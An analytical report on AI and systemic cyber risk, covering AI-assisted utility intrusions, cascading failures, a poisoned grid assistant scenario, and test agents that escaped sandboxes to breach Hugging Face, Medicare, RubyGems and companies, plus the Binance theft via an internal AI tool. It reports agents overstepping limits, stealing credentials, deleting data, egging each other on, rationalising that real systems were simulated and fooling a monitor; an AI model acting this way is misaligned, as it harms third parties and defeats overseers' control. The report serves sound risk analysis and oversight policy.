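The clearest case of AI helping an attacker look for a way into a utility's control systems comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process what they collected.

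The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude recognised a server connected to the control systems and identified it as an important target. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

Most people who break into a utility's office network probably wouldn't recognise a route to the pumps, but AI could point it out to them. Suppose criminals break into the office networks of 200 utilities a year and notice such a route in one case out of fifty. That makes four dangerous cases. If AI pointed out a route in half of the 200 break-ins, there would be 100 dangerous cases without any increase in break-ins.

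Dragos found that the AI contributed speed and basic industrial knowledge but no new kind of attack on industrial equipment. It also said it hadn't seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. These findings apply to the models of early 2026, and the Booz Allen test suggests that later models can do more, at least in a laboratory.

Attackers disrupted water utilities in the United States that summer. The FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states from 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Operators could no longer monitor or control some of their equipment. CISA (2026) adds that some places had to tell residents to boil their water, and that some utilities ran their systems by hand for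 a sustained period.

Yet in August CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). By then CISA had counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers targeted in July, in at least 12 states. The two accounts are compatible if "significant" means significant for the whole country. The United States has roughly 100,000 water districts, so even if each system belonged to a different district, the hackers targeted only about one in a thousand.

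Minnesota was hit hardest, with more than 30 water systems losing control of equipment within two days. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the town's water tower kept people supplied after the shutdown. The plant in Braham was offline for nearly two hours, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, which dates that attack to 13 July. That was two weeks before the main wave, so it may have been a separate incident.

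Shared suppliers probably contributed to the number of simultaneous failures. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had provided several victims with similar network setups, and warned that attackers could repeat a success wherever the same setup existed. Towns with separate water systems can therefore share a weakness if they use the same contractor.

AI would have added little here, because the controllers were already reachable from the internet and often poorly protected. TechRadar reports that 791 controllers of one of the models involved were still online on 17 November. Hackers had also compromised at least 75 controllers from another manufacturer between November 2023 and January 2024, when AI models were far weaker.

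Britain had a more serious outage at a single site. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days. Help Net Security identifies it as a gas-turbine plant. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply.

### What the August warning established

On 19 August, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. This is the strongest official evidence of AI in attacks on American utilities, though it covers less than some reports suggest. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes hackers doing reconnaissance and developing attack tools, which the agencies think is likely preparation for later disruption. The agencies don't name the hackers or link the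 scripts to the July outages.

Sabin reports that the scripts targeted a device that played a key role in the water attacks. The official notices don't support that connection, because the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers.

There could still be a link through the attackers. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, Treasury and the military cyber unit CNMF, 2026) reports that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers in the US since at least March. The group's targets included Rockwell and Siemens equipment, and some of its changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so machinery could become unsafe without the operators knowing. But the agencies' technical account doesn't mention AI, and PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water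 systems in 7 states* reports only that federal officials suspected Iran in the July attacks.

| Case | Known effect | Attacker | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, early 2026 | Break-in to the office network; no evidence of access to control systems | Unknown | Confirmed by Dragos |
| Scripts against Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Reconnaissance and preparation | Not named by the agencies | Confirmed by US agencies |
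| Controllers in several US sectors, since March 2026 | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases | Iranian-affiliated group, according to US agencies | None in the agencies' technical account |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices | Iran suspected | None publicly established |
| British gas-turbine plant, summer 2026 | Four days offline | Iran-backed hackers, according to The Telegraph | None publicly established |

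Two of the cases involved confirmed AI use and three involved physical disruption, but no case is known to have involved both. The attackers in the three disruptive cases may still have used AI. Investigators know that the Mexican attacker used Claude because they recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, whereas a victim who sees only a changed password can't tell whether a model helped. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI speeds up preparation for attacks, but not yet that it has cut off a water supply.

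### From power to water, phones and payments

None of these outages is known to have spread from one essential service to another, so the argument that one could spread this way rests mainly on how the services depend on each other. In *SoK*, a survey of research on AI and the security of critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) found 157 sources on new AI capabilities but only 23 on how failures spread between systems, and they call the evidence on such spread sparse.

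Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, phone companies for their masts, and shops for their card terminals. The power supply also depends on water and communications, because many power stations use water for cooling and engineers restarting a grid have to talk to each other. Data centres need both power and cooling water. In MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), the former American official Philip Stupak warns that an attacker could disrupt computing by attacking a small utility that supplies a data centre. Such utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who also do other jobs.

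Whether a failure spreads depends largely on how long reserves last. If the power is out for T hours and another service has reserves for B hours, then

hours without the other service = T − B, whenever T is larger than B.

Suppose a town loses power at noon, and engineers need six hours to restore it as long as their phones work. The phone masts have batteries for four hours, and the water tower holds enough water for eight. At 4pm the phones fail, with two hours of repairs left. If the remaining work takes three times as long without phones, the power returns at 10pm instead of 6pm. The water tower runs dry at 8pm, so the town has no water for two hours. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure falls, so people may have to boil their water long after the power returns.

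If the masts had six hours of battery instead of four, the power would return four hours earlier, at 6pm, and the water would never stop.

Payments would fail in stages. Card terminals without backup power would stop at noon, and those that use the mobile network would stop at 4pm. A bank's data centre might keep running normally on its own generators, but customers couldn't reach it. A payment failure would affect power more slowly, because a utility with an account at a fuel supplier can usually get diesel for its generators and pay later.

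Spare capacity also limits the damage. Grid operators generally keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, which helps explain how Britain could lose a plant for four days without wider effects. But the reserve runs out if enough plants fail at once, as with banks that cover for one another.

An attacker could therefore aim for many small sites instead of one large one. According to a Dragos report covered by SecurityBrief US, a group called ELECTRUM targeted combined heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland and deliberately tried to affect their operation. The danger to the grid from such attacks depends on how many sites run the same equipment.

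John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that a successful attack on one small water utility doesn't become a broad public threat, because water systems are so scattered and different from each other. For now, distance and variety do make it harder to attack many sites at once, but variety protects less if a model can work out unfamiliar controllers in minutes, as the models did in Booz Allen's laboratory. The protection from water towers and batteries depends less on whether the attacker understands the equipment.

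### Five questions about one grid failure

AI inside a utility could give problems another way to spread. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a company that runs high-voltage power lines and uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and supplier notices, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, which puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

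The survey divides the risk from such an event into five dimensions. The table applies them to the example and lists some of the survey's suggested remedies.

| Dimension | In the grid example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the attacker design a convincing manipulation | Faster detection |
| Infiltration pathways | The false information enters through a document or update | Checks on where information came from |
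| Cross-system propagation | Other tools and neighbouring systems act on the mistake | A map of which systems depend on which |
| Control authority | The operator accepts advice without time to question it | Limits on what the assistant can do, and a safe fallback |
| Response capacity | Nobody is sure whether the company or its supplier should act | An agreed plan for AI failures |

The framework connects data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and deception of operators, which a conventional list of threats would treat separately. If a different team were responsible for each, every team could judge its own risk acceptable. Tracing the connections shows that the company can interrupt the failure at several points. For example, it might not be able to check every document its suppliers send, but it could require a second engineer to confirm unusual switching operations without using the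 assistant.

The framework doesn't give probabilities, so a utility can't use it to decide which of the five problems to fix first. It also fits some attacks better than others. The water utilities in Minnesota lost control of their pumps without an AI assistant being involved, and for them the useful questions are mostly about shared contractors and the ability to respond.

Thapa and colleagues suggest measuring the time from the start of an incident until it is contained, not just the accuracy of the alarm. Suppose an alarm sounds four minutes after a break-in, an engineer takes ten minutes to confirm that it is real, and getting permission to disconnect the control network takes another ten. The total is 24 minutes, too slow to stop an intruder as fast as the model in Booz Allen's test, which needed 16. If the engineer on duty can disconnect the network without asking, the total falls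 to 14. But the plant then has to run without that connection, and its staff can be confident that it will only if they have tried it.

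## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests

Booz Allen's test factory was isolated from real plants. Other tests in 2026 were less isolated than their organisers thought, and AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke into real organisations' systems.

These break-ins are easy to overlook because no criminal or government was behind them. The risk models of Murray and colleagues start from the number of attackers, and the ESRB's three crisis scenarios all involve criminals or states. An agent asked to look up medical spending may well go first to the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An analyst protecting Medicare might reasonably have given that website a low priority, since it holds no patient records for a thief to sell.

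### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got onto the internet during a test in July and searched other organisations' systems for the solutions. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online through previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software.

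Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took login details and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also altered some of Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached its users. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used four accounts on other services. The known harm was mostly exposed data and credentials.

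Even within the test, the agents gained nothing from the break-ins. Most already had the hidden text, but they had read that the test would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

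Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about its systems, OpenAI found that its models were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.

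Hugging Face's defences worked even though nobody knew the motive for the intrusion. But if the victim had been a power company, its government might have spent days preparing a response to a hostile state.

### An Australian health website

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and broke into Medicare's statistics portal instead. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

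OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI attributed its delay of at least 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By comparison, the agency that runs Medicare confirmed the flaw within five days of the email.

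The damage was small, but the case is important because the task had nothing to do with hacking, whereas OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to break into something. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another research agent that got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A third agent made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, though not all were break-ins.

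### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found, and its September assessment adds a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

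Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from it to enter the company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took login details, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

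In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions, some of them directed at real people and organisations, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

### Why the agents kept going

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty test set-up. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. By September, it thought accepting them had been a mistake.

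Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

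OpenAI puts more weight on training. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so cheating becomes more likely if the grading program doesn't detect it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face case. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents also accepted permission from each other. One had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead after another posted "GO".

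These explanations are compatible. The misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached real companies, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why three of the four models carried on, why OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test, or what happened in the Medicare case, where the agent was supposed to look for information online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute, too, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

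Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents independently.

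Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, but this is reassuring only about Anthropic's own tests. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, traced a May attack on the RubyGems repository to OpenAI's agents.

### Could an accident become systemic?

So far these incidents have done far less damage than the Jaguar Land Rover attack, and none is known to have stopped an essential service. One reason is that destroying systems seldom helps an agent complete its task. NotPetya's makers wanted to wipe disks, but an agent looking for an answer gains nothing by doing so.

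The strongest reason for concern is that agents reached repositories that many other organisations depend on. RubyGems distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages there, apparently to fetch public British government documents through another company's servers. RubyGems closed registration for four days. The agents also tried to steal the keys that programmers use to publish packages. The researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had succeeded, though RubyGems found no evidence of it.

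A stolen key would be much more dangerous than a new package. Mythos 5 took its package's name from a document in a fictional scenario, so few people had any reason to install it. With the key to a popular package, an agent could alter code that companies already use. Suppose 100,000 companies each check for updates once a day, with the checks spread evenly through the day. Even if the repository removed the altered version after an hour, about 4,200 companies would have installed it. NotPetya reached M.E.Doc's customers in much the same way, through an altered software update.

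The other concern is that people run the same model in many places, so even rare break-ins could add up. Models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. Ordinary use should be much safer, because most tasks don't involve hacking and released models have more safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But if agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in ten million led to a break-in, there would still be ten break-ins a day.

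Correlated break-ins by AI agents are more dangerous than a few isolated ones, and copies of one model with similar tasks will tend to look in the same places. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had communicated with each other, but they had also inferred separately that Hugging Face might hold the answers they needed. If a widely used public database started refusing requests, many agents might look for another way in on the same day.

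These incidents are therefore weak evidence that agents will cause a systemic crisis by accident, but they are a good reason to include failures that involve no attacker in risk estimates. Open-weight models could make such failures harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases by searching stored records, but someone running an agent on their own computer may not keep any.

### Who has to tell whom

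The table shows separately how long a developer took to find an incident and how long it then took to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face row, the count starts at the agents' first commands on the company's servers.

| Case | Until the developer identified it | Until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days |
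| Anthropic's first three cases | Up to about three months | 3 more days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | About seven months | Date not published |

Anthropic had written to three companies and, on 30 July, was still trying to reach one of them. The other two hadn't noticed the break-ins and might never have known about them without Anthropic's search.

Few legal duties covered these events. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach.

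The EU's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that some agent incidents fit neither category, such as the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents in the spring. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew about the takeover but didn't disclose it, later saying that it wasn't a security incident. OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary framework for publishing such cases.

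Australia plans to require companies to report such incidents. A government review found that the Medicare breach broke no existing law, and ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The recommendations include a new regulator, possible criminal penalties and a reporting deadline, whose length the government has not yet decided. Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a developer is often the only one who knows about a break-in.

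A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident would have helped mainly in the Medicare case, where a three-day limit would have required OpenAI to send its email at least 26 days sooner. But the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 92 days after it happened, and up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed it. In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three cases, the developers would have met a three-day limit anyway.

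Monitoring tests while they run would save more time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring for tests of its stronger models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the method isn't reliable yet. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

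A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Albanese said that Australia's national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would specify how companies must notify the government. A reporting deadline alone would not have shortened the nine-day delay after OpenAI sent its email, but a rule on how to notify the government could have prevented much of it.

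## The Binance theft of October 2026

Human attackers took control of an AI tool belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and on 29 October 2026 they moved about $6.3 billion (£4.7 billion) out of the company's wallets. By contrast, no human attacker directed the AI agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face. The amount stolen from Binance was more than twice the estimated cost to Britain of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, so the theft is a good test of whether a very large loss is enough to make an incident systemic.

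### From a job interview to the wallets

Most public information about the break-in comes from Binance's preliminary report of 3 November. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the sequence of events. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, to install an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's login details. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

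In September they approached a different engineer through a legitimate job site. He had a video interview with a fake recruiter and then another with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. The second interview came with a programming assignment, which he downloaded onto his work computer. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed.

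On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. One of these computers had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later the attackers deployed a container of their own and ran the script that began the theft.

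A crypto wallet holds the secret keys that authorise payments. Binance has found no evidence that the attackers stole any keys. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* reports that they reached the internal service that signs payments with those keys and used it to sign payments of their own, outside the normal withdrawal process. The wallets were "hot", meaning they were connected to the internet so that customers could withdraw quickly.

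Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* reports a finding by the crypto-tracing company TRM Labs that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. El Balad's *6.3 مليار دولار في 4 ساعات.. قراصنة كوريا الشمالية يخترقون منصة باينانس*, which relays a Jerusalem Post article, says thefts continued for about four hours after Binance detected the first one. Binance suspended customers' withdrawals, but that alone couldn't stop payments that bypassed the withdrawal process.

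A limit inside the signing service might have helped more. If at least half the money left in those 20 minutes, the average was over $150 million a minute. A cap of $20 million a minute, which staff could lift only by hand, would have limited the loss over the same period to $400 million. The cap would also slow withdrawals whenever many customers wanted to withdraw at once.

On 31 October, the FBI blamed the theft on North Korea and identified the group responsible as TraderTraitor, which it also blames for the previous record crypto theft, $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The tracing companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis had reached the same conclusion within a day of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies responsibility, and Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) quotes President Trump saying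 "We don't know if it's North Korea."

The attribution is fairly strong, since TRM Labs also found similarities to earlier North Korean thefts, such as signatures obtained in advance and used in one burst. But IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) points out that the FBI's announcement did not establish how the attackers got in, so the account of the AI tool depends on Binance's own statements.

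### Whose AI was it?

According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked tool the new element in the attack and stresses that the AI belonged to the victim. In his view, the other steps did not require a language model: the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused login details and the overly broad deployment permissions.

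Hackers can do all of this without AI, as Segal says, but these hackers may still have used it. They could have used a model to write the malware or draft the fake recruiter's messages, and Binance would have received the same file and messages either way. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quotes specialists who saw no sign of AI, but they spoke the day after the theft, before Binance disclosed the role of its own tool.

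The evidence against Segal is weaker still. According to Head Topics, Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, included "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods, but he may only have been referring loosely to the internal tool. The company's founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned that AI was making flaws in code easier to find and putting every bank and exchange at risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. But he was talking about the industry, and as a shareholder in a company that has just lost $6.3 billion, he has some reason to present such losses as hard to prevent.

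Binance hasn't explained what the tool was or how the attackers used it to control other people's laptops. ITPro describes a "flaw" in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". A patch could fix a flaw, but Binance would have to redesign the tool if it worked as designed and had too much access. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, a step consistent with either explanation.

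An AI assistant is useful to engineers largely because it can read code, open files and run commands on many systems, and an attacker could use the same access to get into those systems. Suppose a company's assistant can run commands on every employee's computer. Someone who controls one laptop could ask the assistant to run a program on a colleague's machine, which would allow it because the assistant is authorized to run commands there.

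Now suppose the company has 500 employees, each with a 1% chance a year of downloading malware, and only five of them can move money. Without the assistant, the chance that at least one of those five downloads malware is about 5% a year. If the assistant connects all 500 machines, an infection on any machine is enough to reach one of the five, and the chance of that is more than 99% a year. The company would lose nearly all the protection it gained by limiting who can move money.

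None of this requires a capable model. A badly configured program for distributing updates could do the same, and NotPetya spread through Maersk with stolen passwords. AI tools probably deserve extra attention because companies are quickly giving them broad access, and it is harder to list everything a tool will do when people can instruct it in ordinary language. A sensible precaution is to let the assistant act only with the permissions of the person asking, so that an attacker who hijacks a laptop gets only that employee's access.

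For the earlier steps, Segal suggests running unfamiliar code only in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the user deletes afterwards. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish staff who report such incidents, because an engineer who was looking for another job on a work laptop may hesitate to admit it.

The theft provides very little evidence about attackers' use of frontier models. Binance says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but without a comparable count for earlier years, that figure can't show whether AI has increased the number of attempts. TraderTraitor had also stolen $1.5 billion in early 2025, when models were much weaker. AI could increase the number of targets, however. The attackers spent months on one company, and if models could conduct the interviews, the same group might court engineers at fifty companies at once.

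### Withdrawals, prices and stablecoins

The table shows the first six days. Most of the figures come from Binance, as reported by The Block, Help Net Security and IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). The prices are from Basis Desk's *TRM Labs Links $6.36B Binance Exploit to North Korea* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | About $6.3 billion leaves Binance's wallets; Binance suspends withdrawals |
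| 30 October | Bitcoin trades at $78,460 and USDT, a token meant to be worth $1, at $0.998 |
| 31 October | Binance has replaced about 90% of the stolen assets with its own |
| 1 November | 95% replaced; withdrawals begin to reopen in phases |
| 2 November | Customers have withdrawn a net $4.72 billion |
| 3 November | 98% replaced; $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen or intercepted; hourly deposits exceed withdrawals |

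The theft and the net withdrawals together took about $11 billion out of Binance in five days. The exchange could bear this because it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of company money. About $5 billion of that was in the same tokens the attackers had stolen, according to DNA India's *North Korea's TraderTraitor behind USD 6.3 billion Binance hack?*. Binance therefore didn't have to buy those tokens in an unsettled market, and changes in their price made no difference because it owed customers bitcoin and held bitcoin.

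The money came from an emergency fund for users, an insurance fund for futures trading and the corporate treasury. Binance promised to restore the emergency fund to about $1 billion but has not published a full breakdown, so outsiders can't judge how well it could survive a second theft. If Binance recovers everything its partners froze or intercepted, its final loss will be about $3.5 billion.

Crypto prices fell moderately. Bitcoin lost nearly 5%, ether 6% and BNB, Binance's own token, almost 10%, according to Yeni Şafak. On 3 November bitcoin was still about 6% below its high for the week, at around $76,000. The larger fall in BNB suggests investors were more worried about Binance than about crypto in general.

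USDT is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze particular tokens, and they froze about $2.67 billion of the stolen ones. The thieves tried to get rid of their USDT first. In one case they exchanged $325 million of it for about $285 million in ether, a discount of 12%, according to *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). Other people were still paying close to a dollar for USDT, so the discount reflects the thieves' hurry, not doubts about the stablecoin. By 30 October they held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer could freeze.

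The clearest spillover was to Aave, a lending service that runs on blockchains. The thieves pledged USDT there and borrowed ether against it. If the issuer of USDT freezes pledged tokens, the lender may be left with collateral it can't sell. Aave restricted new borrowing and deposits across its markets.

### Was it systemic?

The attackers misused a signing service that belonged to Binance, not a component shared with other companies, and the ten blockchains that carried the stolen money kept working. Jaupi, in *Fed, OCC check US banks after Binance hack*, reports that a Binance spokesperson said the company had shared its public report with its banking partners and knew of no vulnerabilities affecting them. However, if the AI tool turns out to be a product that other companies use, they might have the same weakness.

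Other exchanges were only a partial substitute for Binance. None seems to have failed, so people who wanted to trade could use them, but for about three days customers couldn't withdraw bitcoin they held at Binance. This was serious for some of them, but it did not deprive the economy of a vital service, because few people need a crypto exchange to buy food or receive their wages.

Regulators took the links to banks seriously. According to *Binance hack prompted US regulators to check in on bank systems* (Gandel and Anand, 2026), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, began asking banks about unusual activity on 2 November. An anonymous source at one bank reported no disruption and few questions from customers. This is thin evidence, but a serious disruption at a large bank would have been hard to hide.

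If the theft had set off a rush to redeem stablecoins, issuers might have had to withdraw bank deposits and sell government debt quickly, which could have spread the disruption to banks and government debt markets. A stablecoin price of $0.998 on the day after the theft gives no sign of such a rush.

Confidence fell, but mostly within crypto and only for a few days. Fakti's *The Binance Hack Sends a Warning to Banks, Too* attributes some of the record cash withdrawals in Britain to fear after the theft. Link, which runs the country's cash machine network, gives a better explanation in LBC's *People taking ‘extra bit of cash’ from ATMs* (2026). It points to the government's Be Ready campaign, which began a week before the theft and urged households to prepare for emergencies. Total withdrawals were higher than a year earlier in only one week of 2026, and by less than 1%. Any effect of the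 theft was therefore too small to separate from the campaign's.

By these criteria, the theft caused a very large loss to one firm and a brief loss of confidence in the crypto industry. The outcome depended heavily on the firm's wealth. In Newsbeast's *Φόβοι για το παγκόσμιο χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα μετά την κλοπή 6,3 δισ. δολαρίων*, the financial journalist Izabella Kaminska points out that crypto has no deposit insurance and no lender of last resort, which for banks that run short of money is the central bank.

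Suppose an exchange owes its customers $50 billion, loses $6.3 billion and has $2 billion of its own. It can pay 91 cents on the dollar. If it pays everyone in full on request, customers who withdraw early lose nothing and the last 9% of the money owed is never paid, so everyone has a reason to hurry. Binance removed that reason when it promised, within a day of the theft, to cover all losses. Customers could believe the promise because Binance had the money.

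This is also the main difference from the mildest of the European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios, in which loosely connected criminals use AI models against many crypto companies and small banks, some of them weak. In the Binance theft, a state-backed group stole from one strong company and is not confirmed to have used AI. No crypto company is known to have gone bankrupt because of the theft, and there is no sign that depositors left small banks, both of which happen in the scenario.

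The theft therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but it suggests that even a record loss at the largest exchange isn't enough to trigger it if the exchange can pay. South Korea is examining the case where an exchange can't pay, by testing how its collapse could threaten traditional banks, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s Biggest Theft Meets Blockchain’s Next Institutional Test With Binance Hack*.

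## Restricted access and dependence on a few AI companies

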